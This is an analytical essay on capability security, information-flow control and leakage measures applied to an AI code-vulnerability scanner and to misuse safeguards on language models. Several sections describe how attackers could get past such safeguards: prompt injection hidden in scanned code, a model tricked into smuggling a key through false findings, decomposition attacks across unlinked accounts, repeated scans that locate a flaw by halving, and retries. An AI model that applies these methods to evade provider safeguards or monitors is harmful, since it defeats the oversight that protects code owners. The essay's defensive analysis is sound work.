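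Miller and colleagues agreed that this attack works on the system Boebert described. But it works only if any program that can pass on data can also pass on a capability. In nearly all capability systems, the kernel (the core of the operating system) or the programming language can allow one without the other. If Bob may read data but not capabilities from low memory, he cannot take a usable capability out of it.

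Boebert's result does hold when the system cannot tell a capability from ordinary data, such as when the capability is a string of bits that works for anyone who knows it. In a mailing-list discussion, Shapiro (2005) made the same exception for capabilities that rely on cryptography. An access token for a code repository is also a string, so a model that can see it can leak it in any text it writes, including a finding. A harness can prevent this by keeping the token hidden from the model and letting the model only request files.

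The argument continued after the reply. Miller later mentioned that referees had rejected the paper, and Fong (2006) still reported the common critique that nothing can stop a capability from spreading once someone has granted it. Frantz (2015) quoted Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms with extensions to the model. Gutmann (2015) objected that well-chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any myth.

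Leichter's complaint is weak on confinement, because working systems already separated data from capabilities. Miller and colleagues quote a 1988 thesis in which Paul Karger claims that capability systems have a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem. In the same thesis, Karger reports that KeyKOS, the capability system Hardy worked on, achieved confinement. Boebert later called the 1984 paper an "offhand remark". Gutmann's doubt is about practice, so an argument about models can't settle it.

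### What researchers proved about EROS and seL4

In 2000, Shapiro and Weber published a proof about confinement in EROS. According to Miller and colleagues, the proof showed that a capability system can enforce both confinement and the star property if it controls the movement of data and of capabilities independently. *Lessons from the EROS Experiment* (Shapiro, 2004) describes EROS as the first high-performance capability system to run on ordinary commercial hardware.

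In EROS, a component called the constructor starts new programs. Before starting one, it checks which capabilities the program will hold, and whoever requested the program can learn whether it will be confined. Brunswick (2005) quotes Shapiro's explanation that some capabilities are harmless because they are transitively read-only, meaning a program can't use them to change anything, even indirectly. A capability for sending messages to another process is normally not transitively read-only.

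The check covers only a program's initial state, so a capability the program receives later may give it a way out. The guarantee also covers only overt communication. Because of covert channels, Shapiro wrote, a system can confine authority but cannot absolutely confine data. A program could leak a secret by varying the load on the machine, but it couldn't send a capability that way, because the receiver can't turn the bits back into one.

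The proof covers the design of EROS more than its code. In slides for a talk, Shapiro (2004) listed the confinement mechanism as verified but the implementation as unverified. In another message from the discussion, Shapiro (2005) added that his group had used model checking, an automated search through the states a program can reach, to compare the code with the formal model, though he accepted that bugs were still possible. He also reported that nearly all EROS programs ran confined, which suggests that the restriction was practical for ordinary software.

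*seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, extends such guarantees to the C code of seL4, a small kernel that also uses capabilities. The paper proves integrity, meaning that a program can change only what the policy lets it change, and authority confinement, meaning that programs cannot spread rights beyond what the policy allows. A proof-checking program verified the argument.

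Their example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. The router inside it runs Linux, whose millions of lines of code are far too many to verify. The device can still be secure, because the kernel restricts each router to one of the two networks. To switch networks, a small manager program destroys the router and starts a new one. The manager can reach both networks, so the theorem doesn't cover it and engineers have to verify it separately.

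The theorem also requires that the policy not give an untrusted program complete control over another component. If a channel can carry capabilities, the policy must treat its two ends as controlling each other completely. Sewell and colleagues limited what programs could write and left confidentiality for later work. Confidentiality would require a guarantee closer to noninterference, under which secret inputs do not affect what an observer sees. Other researchers have built capabilities into hardware. *Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* presents proofs for a processor design in which every memory access requires a capability.

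An AI agent could replace the router, because the kernel would enforce the same limits on any program. The harness is more like the manager. It holds the credentials and starts the agent, so it should be small enough for people to verify. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults can still occur in a proof's assumptions. For an agent, the weakest assumption is probably that the policy grants only what the task needs.

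### The scanner as a confused deputy

Hardy's story also suggests a possible weakness in code scanners. This is an inference from the documented design of Claude Security, not a report of an attack.

Like the compiler, the scanner works with authority from two sources. The customer provides access to a repository, and Anthropic provides the use of Mythos. A customer who connects a repository with an access token supplies the right to read along with the address, much as Hardy recommended. But if the scanner then applies Mythos to any code it can read, it treats permission to read code as permission to learn that code's flaws.

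Suppose a hospital lets a contractor read the source code of its billing program to write a manual. The contractor connects the repository to a scanner through another company's account and receives a list of ways to break in. The hospital agreed only to the reading, and Anthropic's terms forbid the scan because the contractor doesn't own the code. But the token is valid, the account is in good standing, and the scanner is allowed to use Mythos. As at Tymshare, every check can pass while the deputy, here the scanner, uses its own authority for someone who shouldn't benefit from it.

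Anthropic restricts Mythos because it finds flaws that most people would miss. The model's skill is therefore the protected resource, and the contractor gets to use it against the hospital without the hospital's consent. The objection that anyone who may read code may also study it for flaws would succeed only if every reader could find those flaws unaided. In that case the scanner would add nothing, and there would be no confused deputy.

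A separate capability for scanning would fix this. The owner of the code would issue it for a particular repository and specify who receives the findings. The contractor would have a capability for reading but none for scanning, so the scanner would reject the job. The hospital could also let an outside company start scans but have all the findings sent to the hospital's own security team.

Such a capability is only as reliable as the proof that its issuer owns the code. With that proof, the scanner could refuse requests from employees, contractors and thieves who can read a repository but don't control it. It would not stop a thief who copies the code into a new repository, because the capability refers to the repository, not the code in it. Ownership is also a poor test for shared code, because a bank that relies on an open-source library has good reason to look for flaws in it but doesn't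 own it.

Even a perfect ownership check works only before the findings arrive. The owner can later revoke the scanning capability to block new requests, but anyone who has received a finding still knows what it says. By contrast, if a program misuses a capability on an outsider's behalf, shutting down the program ends the outsider's access, as Shapiro pointed out in the message that Brunswick quotes. The owner can make a delivered finding useless only by fixing the flaw and getting the fix onto every affected machine.

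## How much information a permitted output carries

Nobody can take back a delivered finding, so the provider has to decide beforehand how much each one may reveal. Researchers in information-flow control have developed exact definitions of a leak and ways to measure one.

### Labels that travel with data

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives every file, variable and user a security class. A flow relation, written A → B, means information in class A may move to class B. The relation has to be transitive, because forbidding a direct copy from A to C would achieve nothing if a program may copy a value from A to B and then from B to C. Any two classes also have a join, the least restricted class that both may flow into. With these properties, the classes form a lattice.

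Military classification levels form a simple lattice, in a single line from unclassified to top secret. Denning also described a system for medical, financial and criminal records. A summary that draws on someone's medical and financial records gets both labels and may move only to places with at least those two. In general, a program may store a value computed from several sources only where the join of their classes is allowed to flow.

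Information can move without anyone copying it. In one of Denning's examples, b starts with a value other than 0, and a program sets it to 0 if a is 0. Anyone who reads b afterwards knows whether a was 0, even if the program never ran the assignment. Denning called this an implicit flow.

Designers still miss implicit flows. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found one in CaMeL, a system that tracks labels on the data an AI agent handles. In their example, an attacker wants the agent to send an email only if a customer's bank balance is high. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment that would mark a variable as secret, so CaMeL treats the variable as public and allows the email.

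### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism, and a designer also needs a definition of what the mechanism should achieve. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. For every w, and every user u in the second group, noninterference requires that

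output(w, u) = output(purge(w), u).

A similar condition applies to a single program P with a secret input s and a public input x. If P(s, x) stands for everything an observer can see, then for any two secrets s₁ and s₂,

P(s₁, x) = P(s₂, x).

A three-line program can break this condition. In the following example, from lecture slides by Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, the variable h is secret and l is public.

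```
h := secret
x := h
l := x
```

The observer sees the secret's value, whether it is 0 or 1. Denning's rules would reject the program whatever label x had, because the second line breaks them if x is public and the third line breaks them if x is secret.

Goguen and Meseguer deliberately left out the aggregation problem, in which someone infers forbidden information from permitted information. A scanner's customer could do this by combining several minor findings into one serious attack.

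Noninterference is a strict requirement, but researchers have proved a version of it for a working kernel, seL4. Sewell and colleagues had shown that seL4 controls what programs can change. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, then proved that the kernel also controls what programs can learn. Their theorem covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They assumed that all programs running after start-up were malicious and colluding.

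The work also uncovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. A program that deletes its own capability might therefore learn whether another program still holds one. The researchers excluded this leak by requiring each shared capability to have a spare copy that nobody can delete.

The theorem doesn't cover timing. It also assumes that the compiler, the hardware, about 450 lines of assembly and the start-up code are correct, that the machine has one processor, and that devices cannot access memory directly. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on one kind of timing leak, in which a program fills the processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, and so slows down the next program by an amount that carries a message. To prevent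 this, the kernel must divide the cache between programs or clear it at each switch, and then wait until a fixed time before continuing. The x86 and Arm processors that Sison's group evaluated lacked some of the necessary instructions, though an experimental RISC-V design now has them. The proof is also difficult. The approach first planned caused more than 685 breakages in the existing seL4 proofs, according to the September talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026).

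### Why a useful scanner must leak

Noninterference is the right goal for part of a scanner's work. A provider that scans code for two competing banks wants nothing in one bank's code to affect the other bank's report. A kernel like seL4 could help by keeping the two jobs apart.

Noninterference can't be the goal for the model's hacking knowledge, because that knowledge is in the weights and every useful output depends on them. Let scan(W, c) be the report that a model with weights W produces on a customer's code c. Noninterference would require scan(W₁, c) = scan(W₂, c) for any two sets of weights, so the customer would get the same report from Mythos 5 as from a model that had learned nothing.

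Denning's labels lead to the same result. A finding combines information from the customer's code with information from the weights, so it takes both labels. The customer is cleared for the code but not for the weights, so a strict system would block every finding. It would even block the message "no flaws found", because a different model might have found some.

Denning later became wary of such strictness. In an award speech excerpted in Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Denning recalled co-leading a 1980s project to design a database for information at several levels of secrecy. The mathematical models required a single field to hold several values, each with its own classification. Denning concluded that "security models could lead to dreadful systems that nobody would ever use".

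Garby and colleagues have since proved noninterference for a harness that runs AI agents, and a proof-checking program verified the argument. Their theorem protects labelled data, such as a bank balance. It treats the model as a given source of random responses, so it doesn't limit what a reader can learn from a response.

Each finding is therefore a declassification, a deliberate release of information derived from a secret. Many ordinary systems rely on declassification. A login page that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the right one, and a published average salary reveals something about the individual salaries.

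### What a provider can still control

*Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2007) sorts the rules for releasing confidential information by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A rule that covers only one of these can fail. In the paper's example, a shop may record up to four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. This rule limits how much each purchase reveals but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who can choose them can collect the whole number over a few purchases.

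For a scanner, "what" means the fields of a finding, and "where" means the component that passes findings to the customer. Sabelfeld and Sands describe policies under which secret information may reach the public only through a declassifier. Murray and colleagues proved this kind of property, known as intransitive noninterference, for the seL4 kernel. A scanner built on such a kernel could guarantee that everything the model writes passes through one filter, but not that the filter makes good decisions.

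"When" could mean holding back some details until a condition is met. Sabelfeld and Sands mention software keys that a seller releases only after payment. A scanner could similarly report a flaw's location at once but hold back the explanation of how the attack works until the customer had installed a fix. That would protect against someone who steals the report later, but engineers would have to decide how urgent the repair was without that explanation.

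Of the four, "who" is the hardest for a scanner to check. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic call a declassification robust if attackers can affect neither what information the system releases nor whether it releases any. In their example, a program publishes a secret z if a public variable x is true. An attacker who can change x decides whether the release happens, and one who can copy another secret into z decides which secret the program publishes.

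Course notes from the University of Oregon express the condition formally. Let s[a] be the system with secrets s under attack a, and let ≈ mean that the attacker can't tell two runs apart. For all secrets s and s′ and all attacks a and a′,

if s[a] ≈ s′[a], then s[a′] ≈ s′[a′].

In a robust system, if one attack can't distinguish two secrets, no other attack can either, so an attacker who tampers with the system learns no more than one who only watches. The designer can therefore check what the system reveals when nobody interferes, without imagining every possible attack.

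A code scanner doesn't meet this condition when the attacker is its own customer. The customer supplies the code and reads the report, so a dishonest customer can change the code to draw out different information. Myers and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, for systems that must let some untrusted input affect what they release. The designer "endorses" that input by marking it as acceptable.

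A scanner has to endorse the code it examines, which means letting that code influence its report. With ordinary software, the designer could let the code determine which flaws the report lists without letting it change the report's form. With a language model, any prompt injection hidden in the code can also influence the report. The provider can still enforce the report's form by using a separate program to check the model's output.

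### Measuring a leak

If some leakage is unavoidable, the provider will want to know how much there is. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* measures leakage by how much an output raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Each doubling of that chance counts as one bit, so an output that makes the chance 1,024 times as high leaks ten bits.

This definition gives a simple rule for one kind of program. Suppose there are N equally likely secrets, and the program is deterministic, meaning that the same secret always produces the same output. If the program has M possible outputs, it sorts the secrets into M groups. Before seeing the output, the attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/N. Afterwards, the attacker knows which group contains the secret and guesses within it. A group of size g comes up with probability g/N, and the guess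 is then right with probability 1/g, so each group contributes 1/N to the attacker's overall chance. The total is M/N. The output has multiplied the chance by M, and therefore

leakage = log₂ M bits.

Smith's example is a program that takes a 32-bit number and outputs its last five bits. The program has 32 possible outputs, so it leaks five bits and leaves 27 unknown.

Earlier researchers had mostly used Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty. Smith showed that it can rank programs in the wrong order. Suppose one program reveals a secret 32-bit number in full if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1, while another always reveals the last five bits. By Shannon's measure, the first program leaks about 4.2 bits, less than the second. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, whereas an attacker who knows only the last five bits has about one chance in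 134 million of guessing the rest. By Smith's measure, the first program leaks about 29 bits. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* calls the choice between the two measures a long-standing debate.

Smith's measure has limits too. A program that always reveals everything except the last three bits also leaks 29 bits, leaving eight possibilities for the secret. An attacker who can try several guesses would prefer this program. If a wrong guess would raise an alarm, the attacker might prefer the program that sometimes reveals the whole secret, because its output shows when a guess is safe. Smith acknowledged that a single number can't capture such differences.

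### One finding, field by field

Suppose a scanner reports one flaw in a program with a million lines of code. It picks the severity from four levels and the type from a list of about 1,000, gives the line number, and adds a 1,000-character explanation. The figures are invented, but real findings have similar fields.

| Field | Possible values | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | 2 bits |
| Type of flaw | about 1,000 | about 10 bits |
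| Location | 1,000,000 lines | about 20 bits |
| Explanation | 1,000 characters, each one of 64 | up to 6,000 bits |

The first three fields have four billion possible combinations, so together they can carry about 32 bits. The explanation could carry nearly 200 times as much, although ordinary prose carries far less than this maximum because it is predictable.

Smith's rule is exact only if the scanner is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely. In practice, two Claude Security scans of the same code can differ, and some kinds of flaw are much more common than others. The logarithm is still an upper limit on the information leaked. Each possible output can contribute no more to the attacker's overall chance of success than the chance of guessing the secret beforehand, so M possible outputs can multiply that chance by at most M.

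The line number may help a skilled attacker more than the explanation, even though it contains far less information. Suppose an expert can check 1,000 lines an hour. Finding the flaw without help would take 500 hours on average, but the 20 bits that identify the line reduce this to a few minutes. The expert may then be able to work out most of the explanation by reading the code, so its thousands of bits might save only an afternoon. A beginner could look at the right line without seeing the flaw, and would gain much more from the explanation. Limiting the size of the output therefore doesn't limit harm in proportion.

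*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2012) presents a measure that can account for such differences. A gain function assigns a value to each guess according to how much it would help the attacker. To use one for a scanner, the provider would have to estimate how much each detail is worth to attackers with different skills, and those estimates would be much less certain than a count of bits.

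Another difficulty is that the customer already has the code, and the code determines where its flaws are. Someone with unlimited computing power could find every flaw without the scanner. In strict information theory, a correct line number might therefore give the customer no new information. Smith's approach does not account for how much computing a task takes, and he considered adding this a valuable but challenging direction for future research.

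Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar problem with passwords. Suppose a policy lets a program release a scrambled version of a password, called a hash. Under one well-known definition of security, the program may then release the password itself if no other password has the same hash. The two count as the same information, even though recovering the password from the hash may be impractical.

The 20 bits in the example therefore measure information that the attacker could not practically work out. The line number is less useful if the attacker has another way to find the flaw. If they get another model that can find it in an hour, the line number saves them one hour instead of 500.

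### Many small answers

Counting the bits in one report also doesn't measure what a user can learn from several. Smith compares two ways of asking yes-or-no questions about a secret number. Asking "Is it 7?" and then "Is it 8?" rules out one possibility at a time, while asking "Is it more than 500,000?" can rule out half. Each question leaks one bit by Smith's measure, but after k questions the first method has sorted the secrets into at most k + 1 groups, while the second can sort them into 2ᵏ.

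A scanner's user could apply the second method. Suppose the provider removed every field and reported only whether the submitted code contained a serious flaw. The user could submit half of the program, see whether the warning remained, and keep halving the suspicious part. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 scans would locate one line in a million.

Splitting up real code to locate a flaw would be less reliable, because many flaws depend on how distant parts of a program interact and the scanner might miss some. The user could compensate by removing one component at a time and repeating doubtful scans. A cap on the number of scans would slow the search. Requiring users to submit whole, unaltered repositories would help more, if the provider could verify that nothing had been changed or left out.

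Garby and colleagues found the same weakness in CaMeL. Each run could reveal one bit of information about the secret through whether the security policy blocked the attempt. One bit would have mattered little, but an attacker could use an ordinary loop outside the tracked part of the system to repeat the run any number of times and extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

### Narrower forms of output

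A provider can reduce what a finding reveals by replacing free text with fixed fields. If a report can contain only a severity, a type and a line number, it has no room for exploit code or attack steps. A simple program can check that the type is on an approved list and that the line exists.

Fixed fields also make it harder to smuggle out other data. A model tricked into leaking a 256-bit key couldn't fit it into one 32-bit finding, but it could spread the key over eight false findings, and a check that each line exists wouldn't catch this. FIDES, another system that tracks labels for AI agents, has an option that lets yes-or-no answers and choices from short lists pass a policy, because their possible influence is limited. Its developers kept the option off in their evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether such a value is the intended release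 or a real leak.

A report with fixed fields still includes the line number and keeps most of its value to an expert attacker. But it omits the explanation that honest customers would use to recognise a false alarm. A team that receives 200 line numbers without explanations may need an expert to examine each one, and many companies that want such a scanner have no expert to spare.

Templates restore some of the explanation. The provider writes standard sentences in advance, such as "The function ___ copies data from ___ without checking its length." The model chooses a sentence and fills the blanks with names that already appear in the code. With 500 templates and 10,000 names, a sentence with two blanks carries at most about 36 bits. An instruction hidden in the code might make the model choose the wrong sentence, but couldn't make it add an exploit.

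A reader can still learn from a template what kind of mistake the programmer made and which data reaches it. Templates also work best for familiar flaws. A strong model is most valuable when it finds a flaw nobody expected, perhaps one that depends on several harmless-looking parts of a program, and the provider is unlikely to have written a sentence for such a flaw.

The provider could also return only a patch. Inside the closed system, the model would write the patch and an input that triggers the flaw. The system would run the input against the patched program and release the patch only if the input no longer triggered the flaw and the project's own tests still passed. The input and the model's explanation would stay inside. The customer could use the patch without having to understand the attack, and a false alarm would be less likely because the system would have triggered the flaw before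 patching it.

These tests only show how the patched program behaves on the inputs the system tried. A patch is ordinary code of almost any length, so a model could hide data in its comments or variable names, or introduce a new flaw that the tests miss. A program could strip the comments and standardise the names, and a person could review the remaining code.

Such cleaning cannot hide which lines the patch changes. If the patch adds a length check, anyone who compares the old and new versions learns where the check was missing. The patch therefore carries the 20 bits that locate the flaw, and often reveals its type. Installing the patch removes the flaw, but until the owner does so, a thief with a stolen copy of the code can use the patch to learn where the owner's system is weak.

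## Why a provider cannot tell harmful from harmless use by requests alone

A provider that could recognise harmful use from what people submit could give a patch to a program's owner and refuse it to a thief. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* described making safeguards both strong and precise as "a major challenge", because security work has helpful and destructive uses. Theoretical work on language models suggests that better classifiers can solve only part of this problem.

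### Forcing an output and inferring an answer

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One, the security adversary, tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards). The model is secure if it never produces one, so a provider can check security one answer at a time.

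An inferential adversary can work out what it wants to know from answers that are each permitted. A journalist might similarly infer that a company is for sale from its directors' travel, a new law firm and a cancelled product launch, although none of these facts is secret. Checking answers one at a time misses this kind of inference, which is the aggregation problem that Goguen and Meseguer left out of noninterference.

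*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) argued that judging outputs by their meaning can be undecidable, so no program could give the right verdict in every case, and that permitted outputs can combine into a forbidden one. A constrained interface can avoid the first problem by returning only fixed fields, which a program can check without judging their meaning. But permitted findings can still be harmful in combination.

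### Measuring forbidden knowledge

To measure an inferential adversary's success, Glukhov and colleagues compare how strongly the attacker believes the correct answer to a harmful question before and after using the model. If the belief rises from p to p′, the impermissible information leakage is

leakage = p′ × log₂(p′ / p) bits.

Suppose a question has four possible answers and the attacker starts with no idea which is right, so p is 0.25. After reading some permitted answers, the attacker is 90% sure of the correct one. The leakage is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.66 bits. If the attacker had become certain, it would have been 2 bits.

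The logarithm alone would resemble Smith's measure, which depends on how many times likelier a correct guess becomes. A rise in belief from 0.001 to 0.009 would then count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, because both multiply the belief by nine. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief gives a leak of about 0.03 bits in the first case, since the attacker is still almost entirely unsure, and about 2.85 bits in the second.

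The measure also excludes any confidence the attacker gains in harmless answers, because a provider has no reason to prevent that gain. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, would include it.

In tests on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, an attacker that combined permitted answers gained more forbidden knowledge on average than one that used a jailbreak method, and triggered safety filters less often.

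Leakage depends on what the attacker believed beforehand, which a provider can't observe, so Glukhov and colleagues define safety by the worst case over a set of possible attackers.

### What a limit on leakage costs honest users

Their definition requires a provider to keep the expected leakage below a limit, whichever attacker in the collection is asking and whichever k questions that attacker chooses. Checking every possible set of questions is impractical, so they prove a shortcut. If no single answer leaks more than ε bits on average, then k answers together leak at most

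k × ε + dependence.

The second term accounts for dependence between the answers, and it is zero if they are independent once the truth is fixed. Even then, a provider that tolerates one bit of leakage over 100 answers has to limit each answer to a hundredth of a bit.

One way to stay under the limit is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak L bits, the provider returns the model's real answer with probability

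t = ε / L

and otherwise returns a blank. (If ε is larger than L, it always answers.) Suppose L is 2 bits and the limit is half a bit. The provider then answers one request in four. If the half bit has to cover ten answers, each may leak only 0.05 bits, and the provider answers one request in forty.

The blanks also affect honest users, who get only the fraction t of the usual value wherever the provider applies the method. A scanner that returned one finding in forty would be useless. In practice, restrictions meant to prevent harm have "created friction for good-faith work", as OpenAI wrote when it introduced Trusted Access.

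A less crude method might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that under any method that keeps leakage below ε, an honest user can learn at most ε bits plus two other amounts. The first is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the harmful question would still be about the answer to the user's own question. The second is how much the output reveals about harmless answers to the harmful question.

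Neither amount would let a scanner report much. The first is close to zero, because someone who knows how to exploit a flaw already knows where it is and has a good idea of what needs repair. The second would cover a conclusion such as "this program has no serious flaw". Under a strict limit, a scanner could reassure the owners of sound code but tell the owners of flawed code very little.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem with the history of privacy research. Data publishers used to remove names and other identifiers, but others could still identify individuals by combining the remaining details. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, instead adds noise so that no one person's data has much influence on the published result. This is harder to apply to a scanner, because an average is still useful with a little noise added, but an engineer given a noisy line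 number would look at the wrong line.

### Two worlds that look the same

Random withholding treats all users alike. A provider could instead try to track what each user has received and refuse only when the answers begin to add up to something harmful. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies when this can work.

Sun and colleagues consider harmful tasks that the provider would refuse if asked directly and that the attacker's own model can't complete alone. The provider's answers to several requests, each acceptable by itself, together supply what the model is missing. The provider can link some requests through accounts, timing and other data. Sun and colleagues call each linked set of requests a linkable group, and they call a party that can combine all the answers it receives an access coalition. They assume that an attacker may have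 identities the provider cannot link, so one coalition can include several groups.

To apply as widely as possible, the result assumes a defender more capable than any real provider. The defender sees the complete history of requests, has unlimited computing power and can know exactly which piece of a harmful task each request would supply. But it must allow or block each request before releasing the answer, and it can't see what people do with the answers afterwards.

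Suppose a task needs pieces A, B and C, and three groups each request a different one. A single attacker might control all three groups and combine the answers, or the groups might be three strangers with unrelated projects. The requests, their order and all the account data would be identical in both cases.

The defender sees the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. (If its rule involves chance, assume the random draws are the same in both worlds.) The history is then still the same in both, so the second decision is the same too, and so is every later one. If the defender releases all three answers, the harmful task is complete in the first world but not in the second. So no rule lets the defender block the attacker in the first world and still serve the strangers in the second.

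When harmful and harmless use produce the same requests, further analysis of those requests can't tell them apart. A classifier's score, a summary of the history and a draft of the model's answer are all computed from the requests, so they would also be the same in both cases. A filter that reads the draft can still reduce harm by removing content from it, but it can't discover who will combine the answers.

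The defender can always stop the attack by blocking a necessary piece for everyone. Sun and colleagues calculated what this costs when the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from honest requests for the same piece. Let D be the number of honest requests for the least requested piece of each task, added up over all tasks. If the defender blocks B honest requests on average, the lowest success rate it can guarantee against the attacker is

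success = max(0, 1 − B / D).

Suppose there is a single task, and 20 honest users want its least requested piece. Then D is 20. Blocking that piece for everybody stops the attack but turns away all 20 users. Tossing a coin to decide whether to block it turns away ten on average and leaves the attacker with a 50% chance of succeeding. Under these assumptions, no other rule gives a better trade-off.

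### When honest users are recognisable

Blocking attackers burdens honest users much less if those users form groups that the provider can recognise. Suppose most honest requests for a piece come from long-standing customers, while the attacker is new to the provider. The provider can block the first request from any new group and allow requests from groups it knows. A new honest customer is refused once, and that refusal matters less the more they use the service.

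In Sun and colleagues' data, stopping every one-attempt attack in this favourable case required refusing about 0.8% of the honest requests for the same pieces. When honest users also arrived as strangers, it required refusing 17.5% of those requests. The two cases involved the same pieces and differed only in how the honest users were grouped.

Real attackers may also leave traces, although the theorem by Sun and colleagues assumes they don't. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that a monitor comparing activity across accounts caught misuse earlier than one reading single conversations, though its advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew. This finding is consistent with the theorem, but it means monitoring can make an attack harder even where it cannot guarantee to stop it.

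### What retries change

The favourable case depends on the attacker having only one attempt. With more attempts, protection becomes more expensive for the provider. To keep a piece from someone who will ask R times, it has to refuse R times, and honest users who meet a wrong refusal also ask again. Let β be the share of honest requests the provider is willing to refuse, and d the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack if nobody retried. The lowest success rate becomes

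success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])).

If d is 0.8%, as in the favourable case, and β is 1%, the attacker has no chance of success with one attempt, about a 37% chance with two, and about a 92% chance with sixteen.

This increase depends on how the provider counts refusals. Refusing one honest user sixteen times counts as sixteen refusals in the formula. If the provider instead counts that user once, as a person who never got an answer, the best achievable success rate no longer depends on R. This part of the result is therefore less of a concern for a provider that cares about how many people it turns away rather than how many refusals it sends.

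Retries also teach the attacker what the service allows, because each response shows whether a request got through. If an attacker needs three pieces and each request gets through half the time, the chance of getting all three is 12.5% with one attempt at each and about 91% with up to five independent attempts at each. The chance approaches 100% with more attempts, unless some necessary piece never gets through. The provider learns much less from these attempts, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest customer.

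The calculation assumes that the service judges each attempt without regard to earlier ones. This assumption fails if the provider suspends accounts after repeated refusals, but only for attempts the provider can link to each other.

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on small programming tasks, and none both stopped the attacks and kept refusals of honest users within the set limits. The researchers had to construct the honest traffic themselves because public data doesn't show which users combine answers. The tests therefore show that such attacks can work, but not how common they are or how many honest users a real provider would have to refuse.

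The share of honest requests refused also depends on which users the provider counts. In one calculation, a defender that knew exactly what each request would supply stopped every attack while refusing 0.0155% of all honest requests. But the refusals all fell on people who wanted the same pieces as the attacker, and about a quarter of their requests failed. For a model with hacking skills, many of these people would be the security professionals it is supposed to help.

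### Evidence from outside the requests

The theorem covers only the requests, the links the provider can already see, and whatever the provider can compute from them. Sun and colleagues name several remedies that fall outside the theorem, including reliable identity, authorisation limited to a particular purpose, and control over how people use the answers. Narrowing the interface doesn't automatically supply any of these.

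Claude Security provides some evidence of identity because Anthropic knows which Enterprise customer is scanning. A company that scans the same repositories for months resembles the recognisable groups in the favourable case. But Anthropic doesn't require these customers to join its vetting programme. Scans also cost money, which can discourage people from creating new identities, although Anthropic is giving eligible customers up to $25,000 a month in free usage until the end of 2026.

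Stronger identity checks have limits too. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes checks on identity and professional use that are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An identity check can confirm who receives an answer, but not whom that person will share it with.

OpenAI requires customers to use the organisation, workspace and project named in their approval. This keeps access from spreading through a company, but it doesn't limit staff to a particular list of systems. A scanner is narrower because it looks for flaws only in the code a customer connects. An attacker would therefore have to obtain a program's code first, which can be very difficult for closed software but is easy for open-source software. Checks on a GitHub account or an access token show only that the customer can access the code.

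Control over the use of answers is the weakest of the three. Customers can export findings to their own systems, where Anthropic cannot track them. The product gives Anthropic one clue about what happens next, because Claude rechecks a finding when the affected code changes. A customer who collects critical findings and never repairs anything might warrant review. But many honest companies are slow to repair flaws, and a dishonest customer, who controls the repository, can make it look repaired. The documentation doesn't mention using repair records to detect misuse.

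### What a scanner's user can still choose

A constrained interface helps more by limiting what users can request than by helping the provider judge their requests. In the calculation about retries, an attack fails no matter how often the attacker tries if one necessary piece never gets through. In an open chat, the provider can make that piece unavailable only by refusing everyone who asks for it, including honest users. Few customers of a vulnerability scanner would mind if it never wrote exploits, because they use it to get a list of flaws. Penetration testers who need exploits can apply for direct access to the model.

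This protection works only if the attacker can't get the missing piece elsewhere. Sun and colleagues build that condition into their tasks by requiring that the attacker's own model fail without the provider's help. The condition becomes harder to meet as other models become able to write exploits.

The user of a scanner also keeps several choices. A Claude Security customer can edit the threat model, choose which repositories and folders to scan, and mark some repositories as background, which Claude reads without reporting their flaws. The choice of repository matters most because it determines whose flaws the model will find.

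Suppose a software company and a thief each submit the same copy of the company's code. The scanner receives the same material both times, so it has no basis for giving the thief a less useful report. The company repairs the flaws, and the thief exploits them. One critical finding may be enough to cause harm, without combining answers. Sun and colleagues didn't study this case, but the reasoning behind their two worlds also implies that nothing computed from the code can show which customer is the thief. The account details differ, but they identify the customer, not the owner of the code. To tell the two apart, the provider would need other evidence, such as the company's confirmation that it requested the scan.

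## Experiments with AI agents under capability and information-flow controls

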